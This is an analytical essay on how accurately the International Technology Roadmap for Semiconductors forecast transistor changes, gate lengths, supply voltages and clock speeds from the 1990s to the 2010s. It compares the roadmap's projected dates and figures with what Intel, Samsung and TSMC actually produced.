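The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2007) replaced the spreadsheet with MASTAR, a program by Skotnicki, Boeuf and collaborators. MASTAR used more detailed equations, which its developers had checked against published data. The procedure was still to set a target of 17% a year and adjust the inputs until the model met it.

The presentation changed more. In earlier tables, one kind of transistor replaced another in a given year. The new tables showed planar, fully depleted SOI and double-gate transistors side by side, because companies were expected to switch at different times. The planar transistor was extended as far as possible, and the other two were introduced in 2010 or later.

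They also let each type fall short of the target once it became too hard to control. The planar transistor dropped below the 17% line from 2009, fully depleted SOI after 2013 and the double-gate transistor after 2019. By 2012 the planar version needed about 8 × 10¹⁸ foreign atoms per cubic centimetre, eight times the typical level in Hoefflinger's argument about doping. This presented the same reasoning better than a single changeover date, because it showed readers that planar transistors would continue in 2010 but fall increasingly short on speed.

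The roadmap acknowledged in 2007 that a newer formula tracked real delays somewhat better than CV/I. It kept CV/I partly for consistency, which makes editions easier to compare. It also raised the possibility that chips with several processor cores might allow a lower speed target, and later editions lowered the target.

### Red bricks and other warnings

The roadmap's tables colour-coded their entries. White meant that manufacturable solutions existed and companies were refining them, yellow that solutions were known, and red that nobody knew of a manufacturable solution. People called the red entries "red bricks". Kahng also defined a red brick as "something that requires billions of dollars in R&D investment", which suggests that marking an entry red was also a way to ask for money.

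The introduction to the 2001 ITRS distinguished two kinds of red values. People expected the industry to reach some of them eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any current proposal. They thought the industry would never reach the others, because something else would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. The tables used the same red for both. The ITRS complained that readers tended to treat every number, whatever its colour, as on its way to "sure implementation", and called this a serious mistake.

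When most of a generation's requirements were marked red, people spoke of a "red brick wall". In 1999 the ITRS committee warned that one could block further shrinking by 2005, at a half-pitch of 100 nanometres. Two years later it changed the date to 2003 because the schedule had sped up, not because research had gone backwards.

The industry got past the wall and kept shrinking its chips, although *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes a different "brick wall", the heat limit that processors reached in 2003 and 2004. The colour code makes it hard to say whether the committee was right, because a red value was consistent with almost any outcome. If the industry reached the value, research had supplied the breakthrough the committee had asked for, and if it did not, the committee had given fair warning.

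In the device chapter, the authors also often used red to mark the year in which they expected a new solution to arrive. In the 2003 table, the slope factor turned red in the year they projected for the multigate transistor. The same cell therefore meant both that nobody knew how to manufacture the device and that it was due to enter production.

The editors also wrote in 2001 that they meant to identify barriers and when the industry would probably meet them, not to pick the most likely solutions. They listed devices as examples, without endorsing them. If so, the roadmap deserves little blame for the candidates that failed and little credit for those that succeeded. Gargini's claim that the devices arrived on time treats the lists as a schedule, which the editors had told readers not to do.

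Checking the roadmap's dates requires knowing how it defined "production". In 2001 the roadmap counted a technology as in production when two companies had each reached 10,000 parts a month, so a launch by one company, however large, was not enough.

### How far the roadmap shaped events

One argument that the roadmap helped to bring about what it described is that it influenced how research money was spent. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the American roadmaps to help set its priorities for chip research. SEMATECH, the research consortium, adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and organised its programmes around the same technologies. By 2001 the ITRS had 839 volunteers, about a fifth of whom worked for equipment and materials suppliers. The editors hoped that companies would share research costs more evenly, since no single company could easily pay for all the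 research. US law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust action, which allowed competitors to plan together.

Flamm, an economist who helped devise US policy on SEMATECH as a government official, goes further, arguing that the roadmap process appears to have changed the pace of innovation. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between generations from three years to two, and by the late 1990s the industry was on a two-year cycle. Over the same period, the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices accelerated from about 40% a year to 62%.

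Flamm's own estimates limit how much of the price decline the roadmap can explain. He attributes roughly half of the decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter cycle. Even if the roadmap caused the whole acceleration, it would account for between a twelfth and a sixth of the total decline. Flamm notes that this leaves out other benefits of smaller transistors, such as speed, so the true share could be higher. He also accepts that stronger global competition would have pushed companies toward a shorter cycle.

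New generations arrived earlier than the roadmaps predicted, which fits poorly with a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. If companies had been working to the published schedule, the generations should have arrived on time. The next table compares dates from the 1994 and 1999 roadmaps with the years in which the industry reached each half-pitch. The roadmap dates come from Spencer and Seidel, Kahng, and Gargini and Doering's *A high-level view* (2002).

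| Half-pitch in memory chips | 1994 roadmap | 1999 roadmap | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | – | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |

The error in the 1994 dates grows by one year with each generation, as it would if the dates were based on a three-year cycle and the industry followed a two-year one. SEMATECH, which was leading the roadmap work at the time, was also trying to beat the published schedule.

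An earlier target was four years more ambitious than the consensus that followed it. In 1991 a workshop sponsored by the US government and an advisory committee set a goal of reaching 0.12-micrometre technology by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts at the time. Many in the industry thought this was feasible but doubted that it would be profitable. The 1992 consensus roadmap gave 2004 as the date for the same size. The industry passed that size between 2001 and 2003, roughly midway between the two dates.

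Companies also ignored the roadmap when it called for a slower pace. Successive editions projected a return to the three-year cycle, which would have improved profits because each generation required expensive research and new equipment. Kahng's slides on the 2001 edition give this forecast for memory chips, with the comment "but….so we have said before". Some years later, Flamm found that companies had mostly not heeded the calls for a slower cycle. Like Mollick on memory chips, he attributes this to competition, since a company that slows down alone may lose a great deal. He adds that companies had kept to Moore's law for the same reason before any roadmap existed.

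This is the best test of the self-fulfilling argument, because competitive pressure conflicted with the published dates and companies followed the competitive pressure. The roadmap probably helped suppliers get the many parts of a new generation ready at the same time, but it had much less effect on when that generation arrived.

The industry missed some targets even though it was aiming for them. Chipmakers want the insulator between a chip's wires to have a low dielectric constant κ, because this reduces the wires' capacitance. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and empty space has 1. In 1999 the ITRS called for 1.6 to 2.2 by 2005 and less than 1.5 by 2008, which would have required a material that was mostly empty space. The 2001 edition relaxed these values. Gargini and Doering presented the change as a more selective approach to scaling, made possible in part by better use of the wiring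 layers. A commenter on Semiconductor Digest, apparently an engineer who had worked in the field, calls the successive revisions "ludicrous" and estimates that the effort wasted over a billion dollars, but gives no basis for that figure.

The forecast for the high-κ gate insulator was better. The 2003 device chapter projected that high-performance chips would use it, together with the metal gate, in 2007, and IEEE gives 2007 as the year it reached production. Gargini and his colleagues had also found a laboratory and a budget for this device. The forecast was only partly right, however, because the chapter projected that low-power chips would need the new insulator first, in 2006. By the 2007 edition, that date had moved to 2008.

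Money and shared dates seem to have helped where researchers already had a material that worked, as with the high-κ gate, but money and dates could not produce one for the wires. A place on the roadmap also did not guarantee funding. *Strategies for Closing the ITRS Funding Gap* (Obeng, Knight and Martinez, 2008) pointed out that Moore's law had no basis in physics and that each generation worked only if the cost per function kept falling.

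The roadmap's influence, whatever its extent, depended on the industry having many members. According to the trade site SemiWiki, about 19 companies were developing leading-edge factories in 2001, and by 2016 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries were left. A supplier with four possible customers can ask each one about its plans instead of relying on the common schedule it needed when there were 19. With so few companies, and only two needed to count as "production", one company's decision to wait can also move the date by years, and no transistor model can predict that decision.

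### What can fairly be scored

The device chapter's claim about multigate transistors was conditional. If intrinsic speed keeps rising by 17% a year, if leakage and voltage stay within certain limits and if companies try simpler remedies first, they will need multigate transistors by a given year. The date is very sensitive to the first of these conditions. If planar transistors can reach r times their 2003 speed and the target grows by a fraction g each year, they fall behind in the year

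2003 + ln r / ln(1 + g).

For the same transistor, with r = 2.7 as in the simplified example above, a target of 17% a year gives 2009, 13% gives 2011, and 8% gives the end of 2015.

The forecasters' ambitious speed target made new devices seem necessary early, while their policy of postponing innovations pushed the dates later. These effects could cancel out, so a correct date is weak evidence that the forecasters understood when planar transistors would fail. A date that proved too early may mean only that companies settled for slower progress. A fair evaluation would score the date alongside the speed the industry actually achieved.

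The gate-length projections are easier to judge, because they were fixed in advance and can be checked against measured gates, whatever the speed target was. The order in which devices would arrive is also a fair test, because it depended more on physics than on the target. Both editions of the device chapter put fully depleted SOI before or alongside multigate, and multigate last. The speed figures test only the assumption that the historical trend would continue, because that trend was an input to the roadmap.

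The conditions attached to the dates do more to excuse the roadmap's writers than to help anyone who uses the dates. A forecaster who uses a roadmap date to estimate the speed of future AI chips needs a date that holds even if companies give up on the target. For that purpose, the error is simply the difference between the published year and the actual one.

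## How well the roadmap dated the move to multigate transistors

In 2003 the ITRS projected that multigate transistors would enter high-performance chips in 2010. The 2011 edition put the date at 2015, although Intel had by then announced that its next processors would use them. The roadmap can look excellent or poor depending on which edition is compared with which chipmaker.

### The projected dates

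The 2003 dates come from a note to the tables, which gives 2008 for fully depleted SOI and 2010 for multigate transistors. In the 2005 and 2007 editions of the ITRS, each kind of transistor had its own rows, which were blank until the year production was due to start. In the 2005 edition, entries began in 2008 for fully depleted SOI and in 2011 for double-gate devices, such as FinFETs. The 2007 edition moved fully depleted SOI to 2010 and left double-gate devices at 2011. The text of the 2009 ITRS gave 2013 for fully depleted SOI and 2015 for multigate transistors, and the 2011 ITRS repeated both dates in nearly the same words.

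| Edition | Fully depleted SOI | Multigate | Gate length projected for the multigate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2008 | 2010 | 18 nm |
| 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 16 nm |
| 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 16 nm |
| 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | about 17 nm |
| 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | – |

The figure of 17 nanometres for 2015 is calculated from a set of overview slides, *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*. In them, Allan (2010) gave a gate length of 29 nanometres for 2009 and projected that it would shrink to about 0.7 times its length every 3.8 years. At that rate, it would be about 17 nanometres six years later.

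The table omits the 2013 edition because multigate transistors were on sale by then. In 2011 the ITRS listed the "implementation" of fully depleted SOI and multigate structures among its near-term challenges, and in 2013 it changed "implementation" to "scaling".

In 2003, the roadmap placed multigate transistors seven years away, and in 2011 it still placed them four years away. The projected date had slipped by five years, one between 2003 and 2007 and four between 2007 and 2009.

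### When the transistors arrived

Intel announced in May 2011 that every transistor in its "22 nm" process would be a Tri-Gate device. It started volume production late that year and put the first processors, code-named Ivy Bridge, on sale in April 2012. Intel cut the fins from ordinary silicon wafers rather than more expensive SOI wafers. The roadmap left that choice open in both its 2009 and 2011 editions, which expressed the hope that it would become clear "in the near future".

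The foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, took about three years longer. Samsung, which makes chips for itself and for customers, announced mass production of its "14 nm" FinFETs in February 2015. TSMC followed with its "16 nm" process in mid-2015.

The roadmap counted a technology as in production only once two companies were making it in volume. Allan's slides give 2007 as the year the first company reached production with the high-κ gate insulator and 2009 as the year the second did, so the 2009 ITRS recorded the insulator as introduced in 2009, two years after Intel had shipped it. By the same rule, the multigate transistor entered production in 2015, when Samsung became the second company to make it in volume.

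The next table gives the error of each edition against three possible events. "Early" means that the projected year came before the event.

| Edition | Intel's production, 2011 | Intel's first sales, 2012 | Second company, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 year early | 2 years early | 5 years early |
| 2005 | exact | 1 year early | 4 years early |
| 2007 | exact | 1 year early | 4 years early |
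| 2009 | 4 years late | 3 years late | exact |
| 2011 | 4 years late | 3 years late | exact |
| Average size of error | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |

Whichever event is used to date the move to multigate transistors, some editions of the roadmap were wrong. Judged by Intel's move, the forecasts were good when made four to eight years ahead and got worse as the event came closer. If the date is instead taken from the second company, Samsung, the early editions were four or five years too early and the later ones were right. Gargini's statement that the new devices arrived on schedule is therefore true of the FinFET only if the 2005 or 2007 schedule is compared with Intel's factory, or the later schedules with Samsung's.

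The two-company rule is the better standard because the roadmap had adopted it in advance. It also suits forecasts of AI hardware, because most AI chips come from a foundry. Nvidia's first graphics processors with FinFETs, made by TSMC, came out in 2016. A prediction based on the 2003 roadmap of when such processors would get multigate transistors would have been six years too early. The roadmap's projected dates were for high-performance chips, whereas Samsung's first FinFETs went into phones. If phone chips do not count, the two-company rule was not met until 2016, and the later editions were a year early.

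The exact match in the last column is probably partly luck. Allan gives a gap of two years between the first company and the second for the original high-κ insulator, and the same gap for its next version. If the working group had deliberately been forecasting the second company in 2011, it could have added two years to Intel's 2011 start to get 2013. The ITRS instead kept the 2015 date it had published before Intel's announcement, and it still expected fully depleted SOI to come first.

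### Why the date moved away

Most of the delay came from changes in how soon gates were expected to shorten. In the first table, the projected year for multigate transistors ranges from 2010 to 2015, but the projected gate length in that year, given in the last column, stays between 16 and 18 nanometres. The working group had a fairly stable opinion about how short a gate could become before the transistor needed a gate on a second side. In 2008, after surveys showed that companies were shortening their gates more slowly than projected, the roadmap delayed its gate lengths by three to five years. The projected date for a gate of about 16 nanometres moved from 2011 to 2015, and the date for multigate transistors moved back with it.

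The doping figures for planar transistors changed in the same way. The 2007 ITRS projected about 8 × 10¹⁸ foreign atoms per cubic centimetre for 2012, the last year in which it considered planar transistors practical. The 2009 ITRS projected 7.5 × 10¹⁸ for 2015, and the 2011 ITRS projected 9 × 10¹⁸ for 2017. The doping level that the working group considered extreme hardly changed, but the date at which planar transistors would need it slipped by five years.

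The 2009 edition also lowered the speed target from 17% a year to 13%, which pushed in the same direction.

The roadmap therefore mainly projected the gate length at which chipmakers would switch to multigate transistors, and its date came from a separate projection of how fast gates would shrink. Intel switched at a longer gate length than projected, with gates well over 20 nanometres long in its first Tri-Gate transistors. Gates also shrank more slowly than projected. These two errors cancelled out, so the 2005 and 2007 editions matched Intel's production date. In 2008 only the error in the rate of shrinkage was corrected, which made the roadmap's date four years too late for Intel.

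Intel adopted multigate transistors early because they were already worth using. Their speed advantage was largest at low voltage, which matters for laptop processors. The roadmap's method could not account for this motive because it introduced each new device only when simpler ones could no longer meet the target. A company ahead of its rivals has reason to adopt a device once it is profitable, which may be years before simpler devices fall short.

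Secrecy probably played a part too. The working group relied on surveys and published papers, and it allowed about two years for a new device to go through qualification, the testing that precedes full production, so a transistor that entered production in 2011 must have been close to qualification when the group wrote the 2009 edition. Allan presented the roadmap's overview in March 2010, fourteen months before Intel's announcement, and still showed fully depleted SOI ahead of multigate. The published date did not reflect whatever Gargini and others at Intel knew. An open roadmap is least informative about the leading company's next few years, because those are the plans the company most wants to hide.

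The 2005 and 2007 editions put the end of the planar transistor in 2012, and the 2009 edition moved that date to 2015. The later date was more accurate for the foundries, since TSMC's last leading-edge planar process, "20 nm", went into volume production in 2014. The revisions of 2008 and 2009 improved the forecast for most of the industry and made it less accurate only for the company at the front.

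### The device, the reason and the order

The roadmap chose the right device. From 2005 on, its device chapter called the multigate transistor the "ultimate" version of the silicon transistor and listed it through the end of its tables, in 2020 or later, while the planar and fully depleted SOI rows stopped years earlier. The industry's later move to gate-all-around transistors, which are also multigate, fits this forecast too. The roadmap deserves only limited credit, because inventors of the FinFET sat on the committees. Still, the group correctly judged that the device would outlast a rival that many engineers thought easier to make.

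The roadmap's reason for the move was also mostly right. The ITRS said in 2003 that thin, lightly doped channels with several gates would be needed to control short-channel effects once gates were well under 20 nanometres long. It also expected heavy doping to make the threshold voltage vary too much between transistors. Both problems were real, and FinFETs reduced both. The roadmap was wrong about the gate length at which the change would become worthwhile.

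The roadmap was too pessimistic about one obstacle. In 2007 the ITRS marked the double-gate transistor red from its first year, and named the width of the fin as a major challenge. It put a typical fin at 0.6 times the gate length, which for a gate of 16 nanometres gives

0.6 × 16 = 9.6 nanometres.

Intel's first fins were 8 nanometres wide, narrower than the table required for that year, even though the table showed no known manufacturable solution. Intel's gates were still much longer than the table required, however, so it had solved only part of the problem that the red entry described.

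All five editions of the roadmap from 2003 to 2011 put fully depleted SOI one to three years ahead of multigate, which was the wrong order at the leading edge. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all went straight from planar transistors to FinFETs in their most advanced processes. STMicroelectronics, and later Samsung and GlobalFoundries, offered fully depleted SOI as an alternative for chips that need low power at moderate cost.

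This was partly foreseeable from the roadmap's own figures. In the 2009 ITRS, fully depleted SOI could keep meeting the speed target only if its silicon layer shrank to about 4 nanometres by 2019, and in the 2011 ITRS the figure was 3.5. A multigate transistor could achieve the same control with thicker silicon. The 2007 tables scheduled the two devices only one year apart, so a company that followed them would have had to qualify one new transistor, design products for it, and then almost immediately do the same for another. Skipping the first transistor was cheaper, provided the company could make fins.

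The device chapter predicted that companies would switch at different times, but it showed no path that skipped fully depleted SOI. Even in 2013, when Intel had been selling FinFETs for more than a year, the ITRS repeated a sentence from earlier editions saying that the industry would start with fully depleted SOI and then move to multigate.

### The claim about 1998

IEEE claims that the roadmap foresaw the FinFET in 1998 but gives no projected year for the device's arrival, so the claim can only be about the device, not its timing.

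There is some reason for caution even about the device. According to the 2003 ITRS, the device chapter had no section on emerging research devices until the 2000 update. A transistor that existed only in laboratories would naturally have belonged in that section. The researchers who met in San Francisco that July may well have discussed multigate transistors, but planning research is different from forecasting, and the 2003 edition still described these devices as a long-term prospect.

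If someone had projected in 1998 that the move to multigate transistors would come in 2011, the later editions would count more heavily against the roadmap, because the committee would have had the right date for Intel and then changed it.

### Other changes the roadmap projected

The multigate transistor is the success people remember, so judging the roadmap's forecasts by it alone would give a biased view. The next table covers eight other changes to transistors, memory and wafers. The dates for flash memory and wafers come from Allan's slides on the 2009 edition, and the rest come from the device chapter.

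| Change | Projected year | Edition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 2004 | 2003 | In production by 2004 |
| High-κ insulator with metal gate | 2007 | 2003 | First company in 2007, second in 2009 |
| Fully depleted SOI in high-performance chips | 2008 | 2003 | Leading chipmakers skipped it |
| Smaller "4F²" memory cell | 2011 | 2009 | Still a goal in 2013 |
| Charge-trapping cells in flat flash memory | 2012 | 2009 | Older type of cell continued |
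| Flash memory in stacked layers | 2014 | 2009 | First product in 2013 |
| Wafers 450 mm across | 2014–2016 | 2009 | Chipmakers stayed with 300 mm |
| III-V and germanium channels | 2018 | 2011 | Silicon remained the standard |

If a projection counts as a success when at least one company brought the change into production within two years of the projected date, then strained silicon, the high-κ insulator and stacked flash memory succeed and the other five fail. Adding the 2003 date for the multigate transistor gives the roadmap four successes out of nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 73%, and it wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. The result still rules out the idea that almost every device on the roadmap arrived.

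Longer-range forecasts were not noticeably more likely to fail. The roadmap published the four successful forecasts one, four, five and seven years ahead, an average of 4.25 years. The five failed forecasts averaged 4.6 years, using the midpoint of the range for the wafers. The forecast for the new memory cell failed with a lead of only two years.

That cell is used in DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Engineers measure its area in units of F², where F is the half-pitch, so a 4F² cell takes up a third less space than the 6F² cells that companies had started making in 2006. The 2009 ITRS forecast the smaller cell for 2011. A 4F² cell requires an upright transistor, and in 2013 the ITRS still described 4F² as the practical limit that the industry was working towards.

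The roadmap's forecasts for flash memory, which keeps its data without power, had mixed success. Each flash cell stores charge either on a small isolated conductor called a floating gate or in an insulating layer that traps it. Allan's slides show ordinary flat flash changing from floating gates to trapping layers in 2012. The 2009 device chapter expressed doubt that floating gates could go much below a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, but by 2013 companies were selling them at 16. The roadmap was too pessimistic about an existing technology, as it was when it set too early an end date for the planar transistor. Stacked flash, which puts cells in many layers above one another, arrived a year before its projected date of 2014. The ITRS noted that the first product had larger cells and more layers than the 2011 edition had projected.

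The forecast for the high-κ insulator was the best of those made several years ahead, but it too looks weaker across all the editions. The 2005 ITRS moved the date from 2007 to 2008, and the 2007 edition kept it there. That was a year after Intel adopted the insulator and a year before the second company did. The 2009 edition delayed the date for low-power chips again, to about 2011.

Germanium and III-V channels are a useful test of Gargini's argument that a device must spend about ten years in the laboratory before production. III-V materials combine elements from two columns of the periodic table, such as indium and arsenic, and electrons move through them more easily than through silicon. The 2011 ITRS projected a first product in 2018, with one and a half times the speed of the best silicon transistors and 60% of their switching power. Allan used these materials to illustrate the normal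 path from research to factory, in which the first conference papers appear up to twelve years before production and the first circuits about five years before.

The laboratory work existed and the predicted date allowed enough time, but no product followed. The ITRS had described the difficulties clearly. III-V crystals have a different atomic spacing from silicon, so they grow on it with defects. Most of them also carry positive charge poorly, which meant using germanium for half of the transistors. A chip that combined both with ordinary silicon circuits would probably have needed three different high-κ insulators. Some chipmakers have made a much smaller change, using a blend of silicon and germanium in one of their two types of transistor. A new device may need ten years in the laboratory, but those years do not ensure that it will reach production. Forecasters can use Gargini's rule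 to exclude transistors that nobody has built yet, but it is much less useful for predicting which existing candidates will succeed.

The larger wafers failed for a different reason. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimetre one, so each pass through a machine would process more than twice as many chips. But wafers that size are useful only if almost every supplier redesigns its equipment at about the same time. Allan gave the roadmap committee's dates as 2012 for pilot lines and 2014 to 2016 for production. Publishing those dates was not enough to make the industry meet them, even though no physical barrier stood in the way and a shared schedule should have helped more here than anywhere else. Suppliers would have had to pay for new machines that only a few remaining customers could buy, and would have sold fewer of them because each could process more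 chips.

Fully depleted SOI and the FinFET addressed the same leakage problem, so once Intel had shown that it could make FinFETs in volume, the leading companies had little reason to adopt fully depleted SOI. The roadmap often presented such alternatives as successive steps, so some of its projections were bound to fail if others succeeded.

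## How its projections of gate length and clock speed failed

The roadmap's figures for gate length and clock speed leave less room for argument than its dates for new transistors, which can be judged differently depending on the company and edition counted. Every full edition from 2001 to 2007 projected that gates would be 13 nanometres long in 2013, and the 2001 and 2003 editions projected that processors would run at about 20 gigahertz (GHz), or 20 billion clock cycles a second, that year. Intel's gates in 2013 were about twice the projected length, and its processors ran at up to about 4 GHz.

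### The 1992 table for 2007

The roadmaps were not always too optimistic. The table below compares the main table of the American roadmap of 1992, as reproduced by Spencer and Seidel, with the figures for 2007 in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007). The 2007 figures are the committee's own account of that year's production, not measurements of particular products, and the processor size is the largest the committee thought buyers could afford.

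| Quantity | Projected in 1992 for 2007 | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size (half-pitch) | 100 nm | 65 nm |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 16 gigabits | 2 gigabits |
| Area of a DRAM chip | 1,000 mm² | under 93 mm² |
| Area of a large processor | 1,250 mm² | 310 mm² |

The industry made much finer features than was projected in 1992 but put them on much smaller chips, so memory chips held an eighth of the projected number of bits. In 2007 the committee expected capacity to double only every three years from then on, which would bring the 16-gigabit chip in about 2016, nine years later than projected in 1992.

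The 1992 projection implied a density of 1.6 gigabits per square centimetre, close to the 2.2 or so that chips had in 2007. Finer lines alone should have raised the density by a factor of (100/65)² = 2.4, but memory cells were less compact than expected, which offset most of that gain. Each bit, including its share of the supporting circuits, took up about 10 squares with sides of one half-pitch, whereas the 1992 figures implied fewer than 6.

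Cost explains the error in chip size. Larger chips cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. The 2007 edition set a target of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre of processor. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−defect density × area), which gives 82% for a mainstream processor of 140 mm², 65% for 310 mm² and 17% for 1,250 mm². Lithography machines also could not expose more than 858 mm² at once.

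The 1992 table overestimated progress in memory chips but underestimated the number of transistors in processors. It projected 20 million logic gates, or about 80 million transistors at four per gate. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected 386 million transistors for a mainstream processor in 2007, on a ninth of the area, although that count includes the memory on the chip.

### Gate length

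The later roadmaps were more consistently optimistic. The ITRS's central tables, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), projected gate lengths of 20 nanometres for 2009, 10 for 2015 and 7 for 2018. The 2001, 2005 and 2007 editions had the same figures wherever they covered the same years.

The next table compares that schedule with the 1999 edition's, taken from Kahng's slides, and with a newer one calculated from the starting length and rate in Allan's slides on the 2009 edition. The last column gives the lengths of gates that companies made. The first is the 35 nanometres that Dennard, Cai and Kumar reported for an early "65 nm" process, and the rest are approximate lengths for Intel's later processes.

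| Year | 1999 edition | 2001–2007 editions | 2009 schedule | Made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 65 nm | 32 nm | – | 35 nm |
| 2007 | – | 25 nm | – | 35 nm |
| 2009 | – | 20 nm | 29 nm | 30 nm |
| 2011 | 30–32 nm | 16 nm | 24 nm | 25–30 nm |
| 2013 | – | 13 nm | 20 nm | – |
| 2015 | – | 10 nm | 17 nm | – |
| 2018 | – | 7 nm | 12 nm | – |

The 2001 schedule held up well for four years. Gates had been shrinking by about 30% every two years, and the committee expected this to continue until 2005 and then slow to 30% every three years. After 2005, however, gates nearly stopped shrinking. Intel's were no shorter in 2007 than in its early "65 nm" process, because shorter gates would have leaked too much and Intel could make transistors faster in other ways, such as straining the silicon.

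The worst entry is the 2007 edition's figure for 2007. The committee gave 25 nanometres for gates in production that year, when Intel's newest were 40% longer. The committee needed no foresight to get this number right, but it had kept extending a curve without checking it against what the industry was making, and this carried the error into every later figure.

A year later, the 2008 update corrected the schedule by delaying it three to five years. It also slowed the rate of shrinking, according to the 2009 ITRS, which added about another year of delay. The resulting schedule moved the 20-nanometre gate from 2009 to 2013, the 10-nanometre gate from 2015 to 2020 and the 7-nanometre gate from 2018 to 2024.

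The oldest projection for 2011 was the most accurate. The 1999 edition was nearly right twelve years ahead, while the 2007 edition, only four years ahead, projected a gate little more than half as long as Intel's. The 1999 edition did not reflect a better understanding of the problem, since its figure for 2005 was almost twice the true length. It had projected slow, steady shrinking. Gates at first shrank faster than that, then stalled until the projection matched their actual length. In 2001 the committee saw that gates were shrinking quickly, moved the starting point of its projection to match, and projected later lengths from there. The newer data made the long-range forecast worse because they came from an unusually fast period.

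### Transistor speed and supply voltage

Slower shrinking also lowered the target for intrinsic speed from 17% a year to 13%, which the device chapter's authors said matched the industry's recent record. The 2011 edition kept that figure but warned that it would probably soon fall to 8%. Over the fifteen years that a roadmap covers, the three rates give very different transistors:

- 17% a year: 10.5 times as fast
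- 13% a year: 6.3 times as fast
- 8% a year: 3.2 times as fast

If the speed of real transistors improved by 13% a year from 2003, a projection that assumed 17% was 42% too high by 2013. At 13% a year, transistors would have needed almost three more years to reach the projected speed. This error is moderate and much smaller than the one in gate length, because companies made transistors faster by means other than shortening the gate.

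The 13% may itself be too favorable, since CV/I is calculated and leaves out much of what slows a real circuit. The 2009 edition added a figure that engineers can measure, the speed of a ring oscillator. This is a loop of inverters, the simplest logic circuits, and the time a signal takes to go round it gives the delay of each inverter. In the roadmap's model, each inverter in the loop was five to ten times slower than the bare transistor. Its speed would also grow more slowly, by about 11% a year in the 2009 edition and about 8% in the 2011 edition.

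The projections of supply voltage failed earlier, and the committee corrected them sooner. Kahng's slides on the 2001 edition give 0.5 volts for 2013. The committee raised this projection to 0.9 volts in 2003, and the 2007 edition left it there. Fast processors stayed close to 1 volt, as Taur had expected in 2002. Switching a circuit at 1 volt takes four times as much energy as switching it at 0.5 volts.

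The rest of the 2001 table shows how strained the low-voltage projection was. Keeping the transistor fast at 0.5 volts required lowering its threshold to 0.003 volts by 2013, although Taur estimated that a hot chip needed about 0.2. A transistor with such a low threshold hardly turns off. In the table, its current when fully on fell from about 90,000 times its leakage in 2001 to about 200 times in 2013. Under the 2001 edition's plan, designers would use these fast, leaky transistors only where speed mattered most. By 2009 the device group had stopped letting projected leakage rise and fixed it at 0.1 microamperes per micrometre for every year, a seventieth of the 2001 edition's value for 2013.

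### Clock frequency

A processor's clock sets how fast it works through its steps, and for most of the industry's history a faster clock was the main way to make programs run faster. The roadmap's figures are for the fastest clock on the chip.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 4.2 GHz | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
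| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 7.3 GHz |

The clock speeds projected for 2004 were good estimates. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz late that year. Intel's clock speeds then stopped rising, and its fastest desktop processors still ran at about 4 GHz in 2013. IBM's processors for expensive servers and mainframes reached 4.7 GHz in 2007 and 5.5 GHz in 2012. The projections for 2013 were 4.8 times Intel's 4 GHz in the 2001 edition, 5.8 times in the 2003 edition and 1.8 times in the 2007 edition. The 2003 edition projected 53 GHz for 2018, the last year in its tables.

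The committee had raised its clock-speed projection for 2007 by 38% between the 2001 and 2003 editions, just before the stall. The 2005 edition still projected growth of 17% a year, in step with transistor speed. The committee waited until 2007 to restart the series at 4.7 GHz and cut its growth to about 8% a year. Chips eventually reach a projected gate length, some years late, but clock speed has almost stopped rising and may never reach 20 GHz, so the error in its projection cannot be expressed as a delay.

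One cause of the slowdown was in the roadmap from the start. Until about 2000, clock speed doubled with each generation of chips. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, and splitting the work into shorter steps contributed another 1.4, because a signal then had to pass through fewer logic circuits in each cycle. Engineers measure the length of a cycle in units of the delay of an inverter that drives four others like it. A cycle lasted about 32 such delays in the "180 nm" generation and about 25 in the next. In 2002 Kahng warned that this could not go on. A clock pulse needs at least six to eight delays to form, and the circuits that hold results between steps use up several more. Kahng's slides put the practical limit at 14 to 16 delays and stated that clock speed would no longer double with each generation.

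The design group therefore correctly expected the second factor of 1.4 to disappear. But the group assumed that clock speed would then rise as fast as transistor speed. In the 2003 edition, the projected clock speed grows by 17% a year from 2007 to 2018, exactly the target for the transistors' intrinsic speed.

The slides also include a more cautious scenario, made for the 2000 update, in which shorter gates were the only source of speed gains. Under it, clock speed would reach 3.4 GHz in 2005, 4.8 GHz in 2008 and 9.6 GHz in 2014. The committee therefore already had a much better projection, accurate to within about 50% for the first eight years. The scenario's figure for 2014 was more than twice the actual speed because it was based on the same projected gate lengths.

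### Why heat stopped the clock

Since switching power is CV²f, the 2003 tables contain enough to work out what a clock of 23 GHz would have required. Between 2003 and 2013, they project that the half-pitch would shrink from 100 to 32 nanometres, a factor of 3.1. A chip of the same size would hold 3.1² times as many transistors, each with 1/3.1 of the capacitance, so its total capacitance would rise by 3.1. The voltage would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 volts and the clock would rise from 3.0 to 23.0 GHz. If the same share of the transistors switched in each cycle, power would rise by

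3.125 × (0.9/1.2)² × 7.72 = 13.6 times.

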